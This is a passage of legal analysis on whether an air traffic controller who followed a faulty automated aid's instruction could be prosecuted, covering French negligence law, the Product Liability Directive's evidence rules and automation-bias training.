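Because the controller gave the instruction, a prosecutor has an identified person, a recording of the instruction and a short causal chain from it to the harm. In France, ordinary negligence would be enough to convict the controller but not the manager who cut the training. Just culture principles would not bind the court.

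If the maker broke its duty to design for oversight, the controller does not automatically have a defence. The controller's lawyers could argue that nobody could have noticed the error with such a display, and a fair court should consider that argument. But the Product Liability Directive's presumptions and its right to demand the maker's evidence help only people who claim compensation. A controller on trial would have to get the tool's logs and test results through criminal procedure, and might have to persuade an investigating judge that they matter. The families could therefore find it easier than the accused controller to prove that the tool was defective.

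The training meant to protect overseers could also count against them. A prosecutor might use a certificate from a course on automation bias to argue that the controller knew the danger. The experiments with students give a reason to doubt that argument, since telling them to verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference. If the course had let the controller practise with the tool's real failures on hot days, it would be better evidence that the controller could have avoided the error, and it would have made the collision less likely.
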